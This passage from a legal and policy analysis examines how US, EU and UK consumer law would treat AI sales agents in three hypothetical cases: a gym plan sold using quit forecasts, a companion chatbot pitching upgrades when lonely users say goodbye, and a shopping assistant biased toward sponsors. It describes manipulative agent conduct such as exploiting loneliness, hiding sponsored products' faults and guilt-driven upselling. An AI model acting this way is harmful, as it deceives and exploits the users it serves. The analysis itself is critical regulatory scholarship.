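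The companion upgrade is more likely to be unfair, because the company makes the offer when the customer is least able to judge it. The 1980 statement recognizes undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, but the FTC said it would apply this idea only to practices that are close to coercion and cause significant injury. A single friendly offer followed by an easy way to cancel does not meet that standard. An investigator would want to know whether the company identifies lonely users and times its offers accordingly, how long they keep paying, and whether the chatbot pleads with them when they decline. If most upgraded users cancelled within a month or said they would buy again, the FTC would have little basis for a complaint. The case would be much stronger if the offers were made to children.

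The FTC would do better to challenge the sponsored recommendation as deceptive than as unfair. A shopper can usually compare prices and read other reviews, so a court may find that she could have avoided a poor choice, even though most of the book buyers who saw labels noticed no steering. Her injury is also uncertain. If the sponsored blender is as good as its rivals and costs the same, she has lost nothing, and the manufacturer's payment may help keep the assistant free. An unfairness claim becomes realistic if the assistant regularly steers people toward products that cost more or work worse, especially if it also completes the purchase before they can compare.

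## Abusive practices and duties of loyalty

The fitness customer would probably lose an unfairness case because she could have bought a single month. Congress has removed that obstacle in consumer finance. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, mortgage lenders made loans that people could not repay and sold them to investors, so the lenders lost nothing when borrowers defaulted. Sheila Bair, who then chaired the agency that insures bank deposits, told Congress in 2007 that unfairness could be "a restrictive legal standard" and proposed adding the word "abusive". Congress added it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

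### Four grounds for calling a practice abusive

Under section 5531(d) of title 12 of the US Code, a practice is abusive if it does any one of the following:

1. It materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a financial product or service.
2. It takes unreasonable advantage of her lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions.
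3. It takes unreasonable advantage of her inability to protect her interests in selecting or using the product.
4. It takes unreasonable advantage of her reasonable reliance on the company to act in her interests.

The fullest official explanation is the CFPB's 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices*, which drew on dozens of government actions. The table gives one example for each ground. These are all allegations except the Regions Bank example, where the CFPB issued an order.

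| Ground | Company | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with understanding | All American Check Cashing | Staff hid the fee by counting out cash on top of the receipt |
| Lack of understanding | Regions Bank | Charged at least $141 million in overdraft fees that its complicated processing made hard to expect |
| Inability to protect oneself | ITT, a for-profit college | Guided students into temporary loans they could not repay, then pushed them into long-term ones |
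| Reasonable reliance | SettleIT, a debt-settlement company | Said it worked only for its clients, but gave priority to debts owed to its affiliates |

To prove that a practice is abusive, the government does not have to show the three things required by the unfairness test: that the practice causes substantial injury, that customers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. According to the 2023 statement, a practice can be abusive on the second ground even if the customer's misunderstanding is unreasonable, the company did not cause it, and other customers understand the product.

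Whether a practice is abusive therefore depends largely on what counts as "unreasonable", since every business takes some advantage of knowing more than its customers. The CFPB suggested asking whether the company would have gained as much if the customer had understood. By that test, the fitness company gained $180 from its customer's mistake, because she would have saved that much on a monthly plan.

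In a comment letter, BPI (2023), a trade group for large banks, called the CFPB statement's view of a "lack of understanding" impermissibly broad. The group also wanted the CFPB to prove actual harm, and to allege knowledge and intent, before accusing a company of interfering with customers' understanding.

### Does a wrong forecast count as a lack of understanding?

The fitness customer understands the price, the length of the plan and how to cancel, and her only mistake is about herself. It is an open question whether that mistake makes her ignorant of the product's "risks, costs, or conditions", but the CFPB has twice come close to addressing it.

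In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued American Debt Settlement Solutions, which charged people fees to negotiate with their creditors. Customers filled in detailed worksheets about their finances before they enrolled. According to Covington's *The CFPB's Enforcement of the Prohibition on Abusive Acts and Practices* (2015), the agency alleged that the company knew from these worksheets that some customers were highly unlikely to benefit. The final order declared it abusive to knowingly enroll such people and collect their fees.

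The worksheets served much the same purpose as the fitness company's forecast. But the company that used the worksheets agreed to the order, so no court tested the theory. Its customers also lacked the income to finish the program, whereas the fitness customer could finish hers if she kept wanting to.

Payday loans are an even closer comparison, because borrowers misjudged their own future behavior. These are small loans that fall due within weeks, and many people take out a new one to pay off the last. In 2017 the CFPB issued a rule requiring lenders to check whether borrowers could repay. The agency accepted that borrowers knew they had to repay on time and would face consequences if they didn't, but it found that many lacked understanding because they could not accurately predict how likely they were to reborrow. By that standard, a woman who does not realize she will probably stop training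 in February does not understand her annual plan.

The finding rested mainly on a study by the law professor Ronald Mann, who compared how long borrowers expected to stay in debt with how long they actually did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFPB Finalizes New Payday Lending Rule, Reversing Prior Regulation*, about 60% predicted this accurately, but those who ended up in long sequences of loans generally underestimated how long they would be in debt.

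Under new leadership, the CFPB revoked this part of the rule in 2020. The agency said in the Federal Register (2020) that a borrower does not need to predict how long she will be in debt, as long as she can anticipate the harm and see the need to guard against it. It declined to say that a general awareness of possible outcomes is enough, but it also denied that a bad outcome proves a lack of understanding. It considered the Mann study too weak to support a rule that would have sharply reduced lending. Requiring a sales agent to show customers their forecasts would restrict far less, so a regulator might be able to justify it with less evidence.

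The 2020 decision also gave reasons for finding that lenders had not taken unreasonable advantage of borrowers, and several of those reasons would not help the fitness company. Lenders did not know in advance who would keep reborrowing, and they offered everyone much the same terms. The agency added that systematically offering a "risky" product to one group and a "safe" one to another could indicate that a lender was taking advantage of borrowers. A sales agent that offers the annual plan to likely quitters and the monthly plan to everyone else comes close to that description.

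The company's best defense is that she understood enough, since she has surely heard that people abandon gym memberships. Commenters on the payday rule also argued that the statute concerns a product's risks, not predictions about how one person will use it. That distinction is hard to maintain when the product's value depends on how it is used. In 2019, CFPB examiners looked at car buyers who had bought coverage for the gap between their loan and the car's value, although their loans were too small for them to benefit. The examiners inferred from the purchases that these buyers did not understand the product.

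A court could reasonably go either way. It would be more likely to side with the customer if the company had an accurate forecast for her, withheld it and used it to choose what to sell her than if the company had only a general idea that many people quit.

### A federal agency in retreat

None of this federal law applies to the three test cases as they stand, because the ban covers only consumer financial products and services. If the fitness customer borrowed the $240, the CFPB could examine the loan, but not whether the plan suited her. State officials can also enforce the federal ban, within the same limits.

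The CFPB withdrew the 2023 statement on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, together with a 2024 circular on digital intermediaries that steer people toward particular financial products. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reported that the agency would not enforce or rely on such documents during its review. The withdrawal did not change the statute or undo earlier cases, so other enforcers can still use the statement's arguments, though without official backing.

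The agency also has much less capacity to bring new cases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on December 1, 2026 that the CFPB had started one enforcement case since it changed its priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year historically (*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*). The CFPB dismissed or withdrew 57% of its existing cases and closed 83% of its ongoing examinations. Almost 40% of its staff left between January 2025 and July 2026.

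The CFPB also wants to cut its workforce by 67%, but a judge has put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Even if the layoffs never happen, the agency faces a funding cut by Congress, which *GAO Details CFPB Reorganization, Funding Cuts, and Litigation* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) calls a durable constraint.

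### New York applies the standard to everything

New York's FAIR Business Practices Act, signed in December 2025, took effect on February 17, 2026. Until then, the state's general consumer statute banned only deceptive practices. Skadden's *Businesses Beware* (2026) explains that the attorney general can now also challenge unfair or abusive practices without showing that they deceived anyone.

The new text in the New York General Business Law's *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026) repeats the four federal grounds almost word for word but omits "financial", so it covers fitness plans, companion chatbots and shopping assistants. It also applies to companies outside New York that do business there.

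Only New York's attorney general can sue over abusive practices. An earlier version of the bill would have let individuals do so too, according to HSF Kramer (2026), but the final law lets them sue only over deception. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a practice and order the company to return customers' money. The FTC generally cannot seek refunds as directly, so New York could be a better place for a first case about misprediction.

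Federal law could limit such a case. When Hochul signed the New York act, she said that she and the legislature had agreed that courts should interpret "unfair" and "abusive" consistently with federal law, according to JD Supra's *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act*. A court that did so would have to choose between the CFPB's 2017 and 2020 readings of "lack of understanding".

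An older defense that remains in the statute also limits the ban. A company has a complete defense if its practice is subject to, and complies with, the rules and statutes that the FTC or another federal agency administers. The fitness company could argue that its plan satisfies ROSCA and is neither unfair nor deceptive under Section 5, so New York cannot treat it as abusive. If courts accepted this argument, the new ban would add little except in finance. The attorney general could reply that the legislature must have meant to add something when it extended the ban to every product and service.

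New York has not yet tested these questions on a sales agent. *NYS Attorney General Letitia James sues arbitrator for allegedly favoring lenders* (Ledda, 2026) describes a June suit against Rapid Ruling, an arbitration company. James alleges that the company worked with merchant cash advance firms to "stack the deck against small businesses". The suit has little to do with buyers' forecasts, whatever law it relies on. In November 2026 James announced a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency. *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) says the unit will look at data privacy, digital scams and online safety, among other issues. Such a unit could at least obtain and understand a sales agent's records.

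### What brokers and advisers owe their clients

The fourth ground of abusiveness forbids a company from exploiting a customer's trust. A duty of loyalty goes further and requires the company to put the customer's interests ahead of its own. Investment law has long applied such duties to people who earn money from what they recommend.

Under the older suitability standard, a stockbroker needed a reasonable basis to believe that an investment suited the customer's finances, goals and tolerance for risk. If two funds were both suitable, the broker could recommend the one that paid him more. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule, has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, without putting their own interests first. They can still earn commissions, but their firms must disclose conflicts of interest and eliminate some sales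 incentives, such as contests to sell a particular security within a limited time.

Investment advisers, who usually charge for advice rather than for each trade, owe a broader fiduciary duty than brokers do, and it lasts throughout the relationship. A broker's duty generally applies only when he recommends something, so he can carry out an order that was the customer's own idea.

A best-interest duty would require the fitness company's agent to compare the annual plan with the monthly one for this user. If the agent forecast a 20% chance that she would train all year, and the annual plan broke even at 60%, it could not recommend the annual plan on price. It could still sell her the plan if she asked for it or explained that paying in advance helps her keep training.

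### Loyalty for companies that hold people's data

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that some online companies should count as "information fiduciaries". Doctors and lawyers learn a great deal about clients who can't easily judge their work, and the law forbids them to use that knowledge against those clients. Balkin thought companies holding detailed personal data were in a similar position. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later proposed a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the interests of people who trust them.

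Senator Brian Schatz included a narrower version in the Data Care Act, which he introduced in 2018 and Congress did not pass. It would have barred online services from using personal data to benefit themselves at a user's expense if this caused foreseeable and material financial harm, or if a reasonable user would find it unexpected and highly offensive. A fitness company that uses its forecasts to find likely quitters and sell them annual plans would fit the financial harm test well, though it might argue that $180 is not material.

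These proposals matter most for an agent that presents itself as the user's adviser while a seller pays it. Suppose an assistant introduces itself as "your personal shopper" and earns a commission on certain blenders. A loyal assistant could recommend one of them only if it would have done so without the commission. It would have to apply the same standards to every blender, mention a cheaper one that would do the job, and ask how often the user makes smoothies before suggesting a $400 model. It also couldn't use what it had learned about the user's moods to time its offers.

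Disclosure alone might not be enough. An investment adviser can keep some conflicts of interest if the client gives informed consent. But a shopper who sees the word "Sponsored" has hardly consented to biased advice, especially if she doesn't notice the steering, as most of the book buyers didn't.

### Objections to a duty of loyalty

Critics consider the duty of loyalty too vague. A broker's customer usually wants a good return at a tolerable risk, which others can roughly assess. It is harder to judge whether spending the evening with a chatbot is in a lonely person's best interest, and a regulator who tried could end up telling people how to live. This is a good reason to prefer specific prohibitions to a general command to serve users. For example, a regulator could ban paid bias in advice that a company presents as impartial.

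Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen raised a different problem in 2019. Many large technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties to shareholders. If a company profits by exploiting its users' data, its directors would have to serve two groups with opposed interests. Balkin answers that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a statutory duty to users would come first. That settles most of the legal conflict, but the company would still have a strong incentive to interpret the duty as narrowly as possible.

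A duty of loyalty could also reduce the number of free services, since sponsors' payments help keep assistants free. People who can't afford a subscription might lose useful advice. But brokers still earn commissions under Regulation Best Interest, and an assistant could still show ads beside its answers. It would lose only the extra money that sponsors would pay to influence the answers. We don't know how many free services depend on that money, but the companies that promise to keep ads out of their answers evidently expect to manage without it.

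Balkin also hoped that fiduciary status would help rules on companies' speech survive First Amendment challenges, because governments have traditionally had more freedom to regulate what professionals tell their clients. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* weakens that argument, at least for rules that favor one viewpoint.

### Abusiveness and loyalty in the three cases

The fitness plan is more vulnerable to a claim of abusiveness than to one of deception or unfairness, but only where the abusiveness standard applies. In New York, the attorney general could argue that the company took unreasonable advantage of the customer's failure to understand how likely she was to quit. The case would be weak if the agent offered everyone both plans in the same words, and fairly strong if the agent used the forecast to decide who heard about the monthly plan. A best-interest duty would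 bar the agent from recommending the annual plan on the basis of price, but would still let it sell the plan to someone who asked for it.

For the companion upgrade, the attorney general would probably rely on the user's inability to protect her interests. In the ITT case, the court held that this inability can be relative to a much stronger company and need not be absolute. In another CFPB case, the payday lender Ace Cash Express created an artificial sense of urgency to push struggling borrowers into new loans. A companion that uses a lonely user's goodbye to sell her a subscription puts milder pressure on her. One polite offer would probably not be abusive, since she can refuse it or cancel later, but repeated offers to people the company has identified as lonely might be. If the chatbot also says it only wants what is best for her, she has some basis for relying on it, and a duty of loyalty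 would require the company to wait for a better moment.

The sponsored recommendation fits the ground of reasonable reliance best. The 2023 statement said that people should be able to rely on companies that help them choose among providers, and that some forms of steering and self-dealing abuse this trust. Relying on the assistant is less reasonable if the label plainly tells shoppers that sponsors influence the comparison. If the company calls its assistant impartial or describes it as the shopper's adviser, New York would have a good case against paid praise and one-sided doubts. Under a duty of loyalty, the assistant could still list the sponsored blender but would have to point out that blender's faults as readily as its rivals'.

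## Manipulation and distorted choice in EU and UK law

European law comes closer than US federal law to describing what may go wrong in these sales. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to distort a buyer's choice unfairly, and authorities can enforce it without proving that anyone lost money. All 27 EU member states have written it into national law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the Directive, describes the Directive as a general safety net that covers conduct before, during and after a sale, including by companies based outside the EU.

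### When a practice distorts a choice

Under the Directive's general clause, a commercial practice is unfair if it meets two conditions:

1. It falls short of professional diligence, which is the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from a trader, judged by honest market practice or good faith.
2. It materially distorts the economic behavior of the average consumer, or is likely to.

A practice materially distorts a person's behavior when it impairs their ability to make an informed decision enough that they decide differently. The fitness customer might well have bought a single month if she had seen the company's forecast. But the company's conduct has to cause the impairment. If she arrived excited, read the terms and paid, the agent did little to weaken her judgment. An authority would have a stronger case if the agent had spent twenty minutes getting her to picture herself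 in June.

Professional diligence is also hard to apply here. Gyms have long sold annual memberships in January, so the company can argue that it follows ordinary market practice. But the practice must also be honest, and it is hard to see how a company acting in good faith would mention the monthly plan only to customers it expects to stay. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, wants legislators to settle the question by stating that exploiting customers' "digital vulnerability" breaches professional diligence.

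An authority does not need to apply the general clause if a practice is misleading or aggressive. The EU's Court of Justice held in *CHS Tour Services* (2013) that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader took proper care. As in US law, a true statement can mislead through its overall presentation. The European rule on omissions is broader than the US one, because a trader must not leave out material information that the average consumer needs, in context, to make an informed decision, whereas the FTC generally has to show that the omission made some claim or belief misleading.

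The Directive lists the material information that a trader must include in an offer, such as the product's main characteristics, the price and the trader's identity. The Court held in *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016) that this list is exhaustive, and it doesn't include predictions about the buyer. This weakens any argument by the fitness customer that she needed the forecast. The Court added that an offer containing everything on the list can still be misleading in other ways, so she would have a better argument if the agent's presentation had implied that the annual plan suited her.

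A practice is aggressive if the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, with or without a threat. Authorities consider the timing and persistence of the sales effort, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

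In *Orange Polska* (2019), the Court of Justice held that having a courier bring a phone contract to a consumer's home and wait for a signature is not aggressive in itself, because undue influence requires pressure that forces the consumer's will. A courier who made people uncomfortable about taking time to read the contract could cross that line. A companion chatbot that pleads with the user not to leave is more like this second courier, whereas making one friendly offer is closer to waiting for a signature.

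The Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive gives an example closer to a sales agent. A trader learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their personal life, and uses this to time emotional advertisements. The Commission says this targeting could be undue influence, which suggests that knowing a lot about someone can itself put a trader in a position of power.

A company also can't defend itself by saying that its agent wrote a particular pitch only once. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court held that a company could commit an unfair practice by giving wrong information to a single customer.

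### The average consumer and her biases

Courts applying EU law judge most commercial practices by their effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably informed, observant and circumspect. They can decide how such a person would typically react without a survey. This standard could easily defeat a case about misprediction, because a circumspect person would surely learn from past mispredictions, such as having bought a gym membership she rarely used.

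The Court of Justice considered the problem in *Compass Banca*, decided in November 2024. The Italian lender Compass had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, thought this could make people believe they had to take the insurance to get the loan. It found the practice aggressive and fined Compass €4.7 million. An Italian court then asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is a rational economic agent, or someone who often decides on limited information and can be swayed by how an offer is framed.

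The Court kept the old definition but added that it does not rule out that cognitive biases may impair a person's decisions. A bias counts only if the evidence shows that, in the particular circumstances, it could materially distort the behavior of a reasonably informed and circumspect person. The Court also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always an aggressive practice. Once an authority establishes that a trader's practice is unfair, it may require the trader to give customers time to reflect between signing the two contracts, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well.

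After *Compass Banca*, the fitness company can't win simply by arguing that a careful person never gets carried away. Research on projection bias is now relevant evidence, but it would not be enough alone, since an experiment with snacks doesn't show what happened to people who talked to this agent. As in a US unfairness case, the company's own tests would probably be more useful.

The projection bias in the fitness plan can affect a buyer before she opens the app, whereas the framing in *Compass Banca* works through the presentation, which the trader controls. For the fitness plan, an authority therefore still has to identify something the seller did to exploit the bias.

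The Directive has a separate test for people who are especially vulnerable to a practice because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably foresee that the practice would distort only that group's behavior, authorities judge it by its effect on the group's average member. The list doesn't include loneliness, and lonely people aren't necessarily credulous. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that online vulnerability depends on the situation, and that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Her description also fits a buyer acting on a New Year's resolution, although few judges would call enthusiasm a vulnerability.

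### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans harmful influence by AI systems that use manipulative techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) or exploit certain vulnerabilities (Article 5(1)(b)). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans began to apply in February 2025, before lawmakers revised some of the Act's compliance dates (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). The Commission published guidelines on the bans that same month, but they do not bind courts.

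The ban on manipulation applies to subliminal techniques and to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. According to the guidelines, no human needs to have intended the manipulation, because a system can learn such techniques from its training data or from the feedback it receives. A company could fall under the ban if its agent discovered by trial and error that making users feel guilty sells more subscriptions. Ordinary persuasion is not banned if it is transparent and respects people's autonomy, and the Act's preamble protects common and legitimate advertising that complies with the law.

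The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies whatever technique is used, but the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The guidelines extend this to some temporary situations, such as unemployment or heavy debt. Under the guidelines, loneliness does not qualify because anyone may experience it, though a system that exploits loneliness could fall under the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). Lonely users of a companion chatbot would therefore have to rely on that ban unless they were also, for example, children or in severe financial difficulty.

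The ban on manipulation uses wording from the Directive. It covers only techniques whose aim or effect is to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The book experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can have this effect.

An authority has to show that the technique caused the decision and that the decision caused harm or is "reasonably likely" to cause it. It could test whether the technique caused the decision by comparing the agent with a neutral version. Harm is harder to show for a fitness plan, since some buyers keep training and others would have wasted the money on a different gym.

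**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, duration and reversibility, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects accumulate. A customer who barely uses her annual plan pays $240 and, by the earlier estimate, loses about $180 of it. A court would be very unlikely to call this significant harm to one customer, unless she was so poor that losing the money meant she couldn't pay her rent.

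The authority has a somewhat better argument if it adds up the losses. Article 5(1)(a) refers to harm to a person or a "group of persons", and US courts have accepted combined losses in unfairness cases. But the European legislators placed these bans beside others on social scoring and some forms of facial recognition, which suggests that they had graver harms in mind. The argument is weaker under Article 5(1)(b), which mentions only harm to the person or another person.

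The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to the three test cases.

| | Fitness plan | Companion upgrade | Sponsored recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technique** | Doubtful if the agent makes the same offer to everyone | Plausible if the chatbot exploits the goodbye | Plausible if the assistant hides its bias |
| **Impaired decision** | Doubtful, since the buyer arrived excited | Depends on the user's state and the pressure | Likely if shoppers don't notice the steering |
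| **Causation** | Requires a comparison with a neutral agent | Requires sales data, beyond evidence of longer chats | Easiest to test, by removing the sponsor |
| **Significant harm** | Very unlikely | Unlikely from the fee, possible from dependence | Very unlikely for a household product |

Only the companion upgrade could realistically meet the harm requirement. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people attached, leading to addiction-like behavior and potentially to suicide. Paying for a $20 subscription is a far less serious harm, but a company that deepened such an attachment to keep the payments coming would be at risk. Roeingh (2026) notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators did not design Article 5 with human-chatbot relationships in mind.

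### A ban that misses most chatbots

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, another EU law, forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It seems to offer an easier route to regulation because it does not require significant harm.

Two limits keep Article 25 from applying to most of what sales agents do. First, it applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' content and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A private conversation with a fitness chatbot does not reach the public, so it falls outside this definition. Second, Article 25 excludes any practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law already covers. The Directive covers practically everything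 a company does to sell to consumers, so even a marketplace's own shopping assistant would mostly fall outside Article 25.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act to close this gap. The Act would replace the Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add a chapter of more specific rules for digital markets. Breaching those rules would automatically count as unfair. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a regulation would also let the Commission itself investigate some cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

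None of this is law yet. When the proposal appeared, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still had to take positions on it. Negotiations over a law of this size usually take more than a year, and the rules would apply only a year after the final text entered into force, so they are unlikely to apply before 2028.

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply much the same ban on dark patterns as the Digital Services Act to every trader with an online interface. The proposal also lists 62 practices that are always unfair, ten of them dark patterns. Dolejš's examples in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. The Commission could add dark patterns later without going back to the legislature.

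A chat window is presumably an online interface, so the general ban could reach a chatbot that shames a user for declining an upgrade. It is less clear whether the words of a friendly pitch are part of how a company designs or operates the interface. The words probably are if the company instructed the model to raise doubts about rival products. If the model learned to do this without being instructed to, the authority would have to argue that the company operates the system and is responsible for what it writes, even if nobody planned it.

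According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 recognizes that autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, said the rules would cover AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong interaction. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that this proposal and another from September are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

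Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch, though. The Commission considered having such features switched off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and users' experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that the switches will become as tiresome as cookie banners. With the companion upgrade, a lonely user may also value the behavior that keeps her talking, and so have little reason to look for the switch.

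Another provision may matter more to her. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which confirms how authorities already interpreted the Directive. Pressure from a companion to stay after a user has said goodbye could then count as an aggressive practice, even if she never pays for anything.

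The proposed vulnerability test would include people affected by a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as categories such as age. But the gravity requirement sets a high threshold. Recent bereavement would surely meet it, an ordinary lonely evening might not, and making a New Year's resolution almost certainly wouldn't.

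The proposal is also narrower in places than the Commission's preparatory work suggested. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the option preferred in the impact assessment included a ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general. The ban in Article 12 covers only profiling minors and using sensitive categories of data, such as health data. Article 13 restricts harmful personalized prices, but only if the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A company could still charge the optimistic gym-goer more because of his optimism, since he is neither a minor nor vulnerable.

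*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes rules under which a free trial could not become a paid plan without the customer's active acceptance, companies would have to send renewal reminders, and customers could cancel online in a few clicks and reach a human. These rules cover how a subscription starts, renews and ends, so a company could comply with all of them and still sell an annual plan to someone it expects to quit in five weeks.

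Article 26 would apply to companies that offer consumers software that can conclude contracts for them. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that users would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. Whatever the user chose, if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a product or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation. Dolejš cites Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission relied on, as saying that this duty should keep shopping agents from becoming "double agents".

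William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty. It is weaker than the duties scholars have proposed in the United States, because the agent may still favor the sponsored blender as long as it mentions the commission and asks. The book experiment gives reason to doubt that mentioning the commission will do much. An assistant that can recommend products but not buy them would seem to fall outside Article 26.

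### The United Kingdom's faster enforcement

The UK kept the Directive's approach after leaving the EU. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned misleading and aggressive practices and breaches of professional diligence, and listed other practices that are always unfair. British courts no longer have to follow new EU rulings such as *Compass Banca*, but they may take them into account.

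The 2024 Act differs in one way that would help the companion's user. Under the Act, people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity, and those circumstances need not be especially grave, as they must be under the Commission's new proposal. The CMA could therefore argue that when a company offers upgrades to users it has identified as lonely, the offer should be judged by its effect on the average lonely user. The CMA would still have to show that the offer was misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair.

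The main change is in enforcement. The CMA can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court, and it can also order the company to compensate customers. In November 2025 it opened its first eight investigations under these powers, into online prices and sales pressure. One was about whether Gold's Gym had left a joining fee out of the membership price on its website. As in the United States, the regulator started with what a gym charges, which is much easier to prove than what the gym knows about its members' future attendance.

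The CMA has also published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. The CMA treats a company as responsible for what its agent tells customers, much as it would be for what an employee tells them, even if another firm built the agent. It also expects companies to check how their agents perform and to correct problems quickly. On October 30, 2026, the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications described how existing law applies to personal AI agents in DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The DRCF is the forum through which these regulators cooperate. The UK has no general counterpart to the AI Act's bans on manipulation, so it relies mainly on the ordinary rules on unfair practices.

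### Rules and cases about chatbots themselves

The newest proposals about companion chatbots mainly protect children. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require companions that minors can access to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would apply the same duty to general conversational chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Satisfaction gaps are difficult to test for the same reason. The proposal would not directly protect an adult who buys the companion upgrade.

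China's internet regulator addressed emotional manipulation more explicitly in draft rules published in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft would have forbidden providers to lead users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". It would also have required emotional companions to offer an easy way to exit and to stop when a user asked to leave. That last rule suits the companion upgrade well because it applies when the user tries to leave and doesn't require proof that the user was lonely, was deceived or lost money. The ban on causing "unreasonable" decisions is more troubling, since officials would have to decide which purchases are reasonable.

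European authorities have acted against chatbots on other grounds. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million and criticized its age checks, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). Italy's competition authority used consumer law against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which it accused of not warning users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case after the company promised better warnings. Neither action was about an agent selling people things they would later regret. An authority bringing such a case would have to rely largely on precedents about lenders, couriers and websites.

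### How the three sales would fare

The sponsored recommendation is the easiest to challenge in both the EU and the UK. The Directive's list of banned practices includes showing paid search results without clearly disclosing the payment. The "Sponsored" label may satisfy that rule, but the comparison itself could still be misleading. If the assistant hides a sponsored blender's faults while stressing those of its rivals, an authority could treat this as a misleading presentation or omission. The authority would not have to prove that the shopper paid too much, only that the average consumer was likely to make a different decision as a result, even one as small as clicking through to one shop instead of another.

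The fitness plan would probably be lawful. Under *Compass Banca*, an authority could argue that enthusiasm can impair even a sensible person's judgment, but a company that offers everyone the same clearly described plans has done little to distort anyone's choice. The result could change if the agent waited for signs that a customer had resolved to exercise, or kept the monthly plan from people with poor forecasts. An authority could then argue that the company used its knowledge in bad faith and that customers would otherwise have chosen differently. Its case would be stronger than the FTC's because it wouldn't depend on whether the customer could reasonably have avoided the loss. The AI Act would not help the authority, because losing part of $240 is not significant harm.

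The companion upgrade falls between these two cases, and much depends on what the company knows. Bad timing alone is weak evidence that an offer is aggressive. But if the company's software infers that a user is lonely, holds the offer until she says goodbye and acts hurt when she refuses, then knowledge, timing and persistence all count against the company. The British rules seem slightly more favorable to her because they recognize vulnerable circumstances regardless of how grave they are. A company that made a single offer at another time of day, and described the features of the $20 tier instead of the closeness it would bring, would face little legal risk under either regime.

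## Cooling-off periods, usage disclosure and renewal checks

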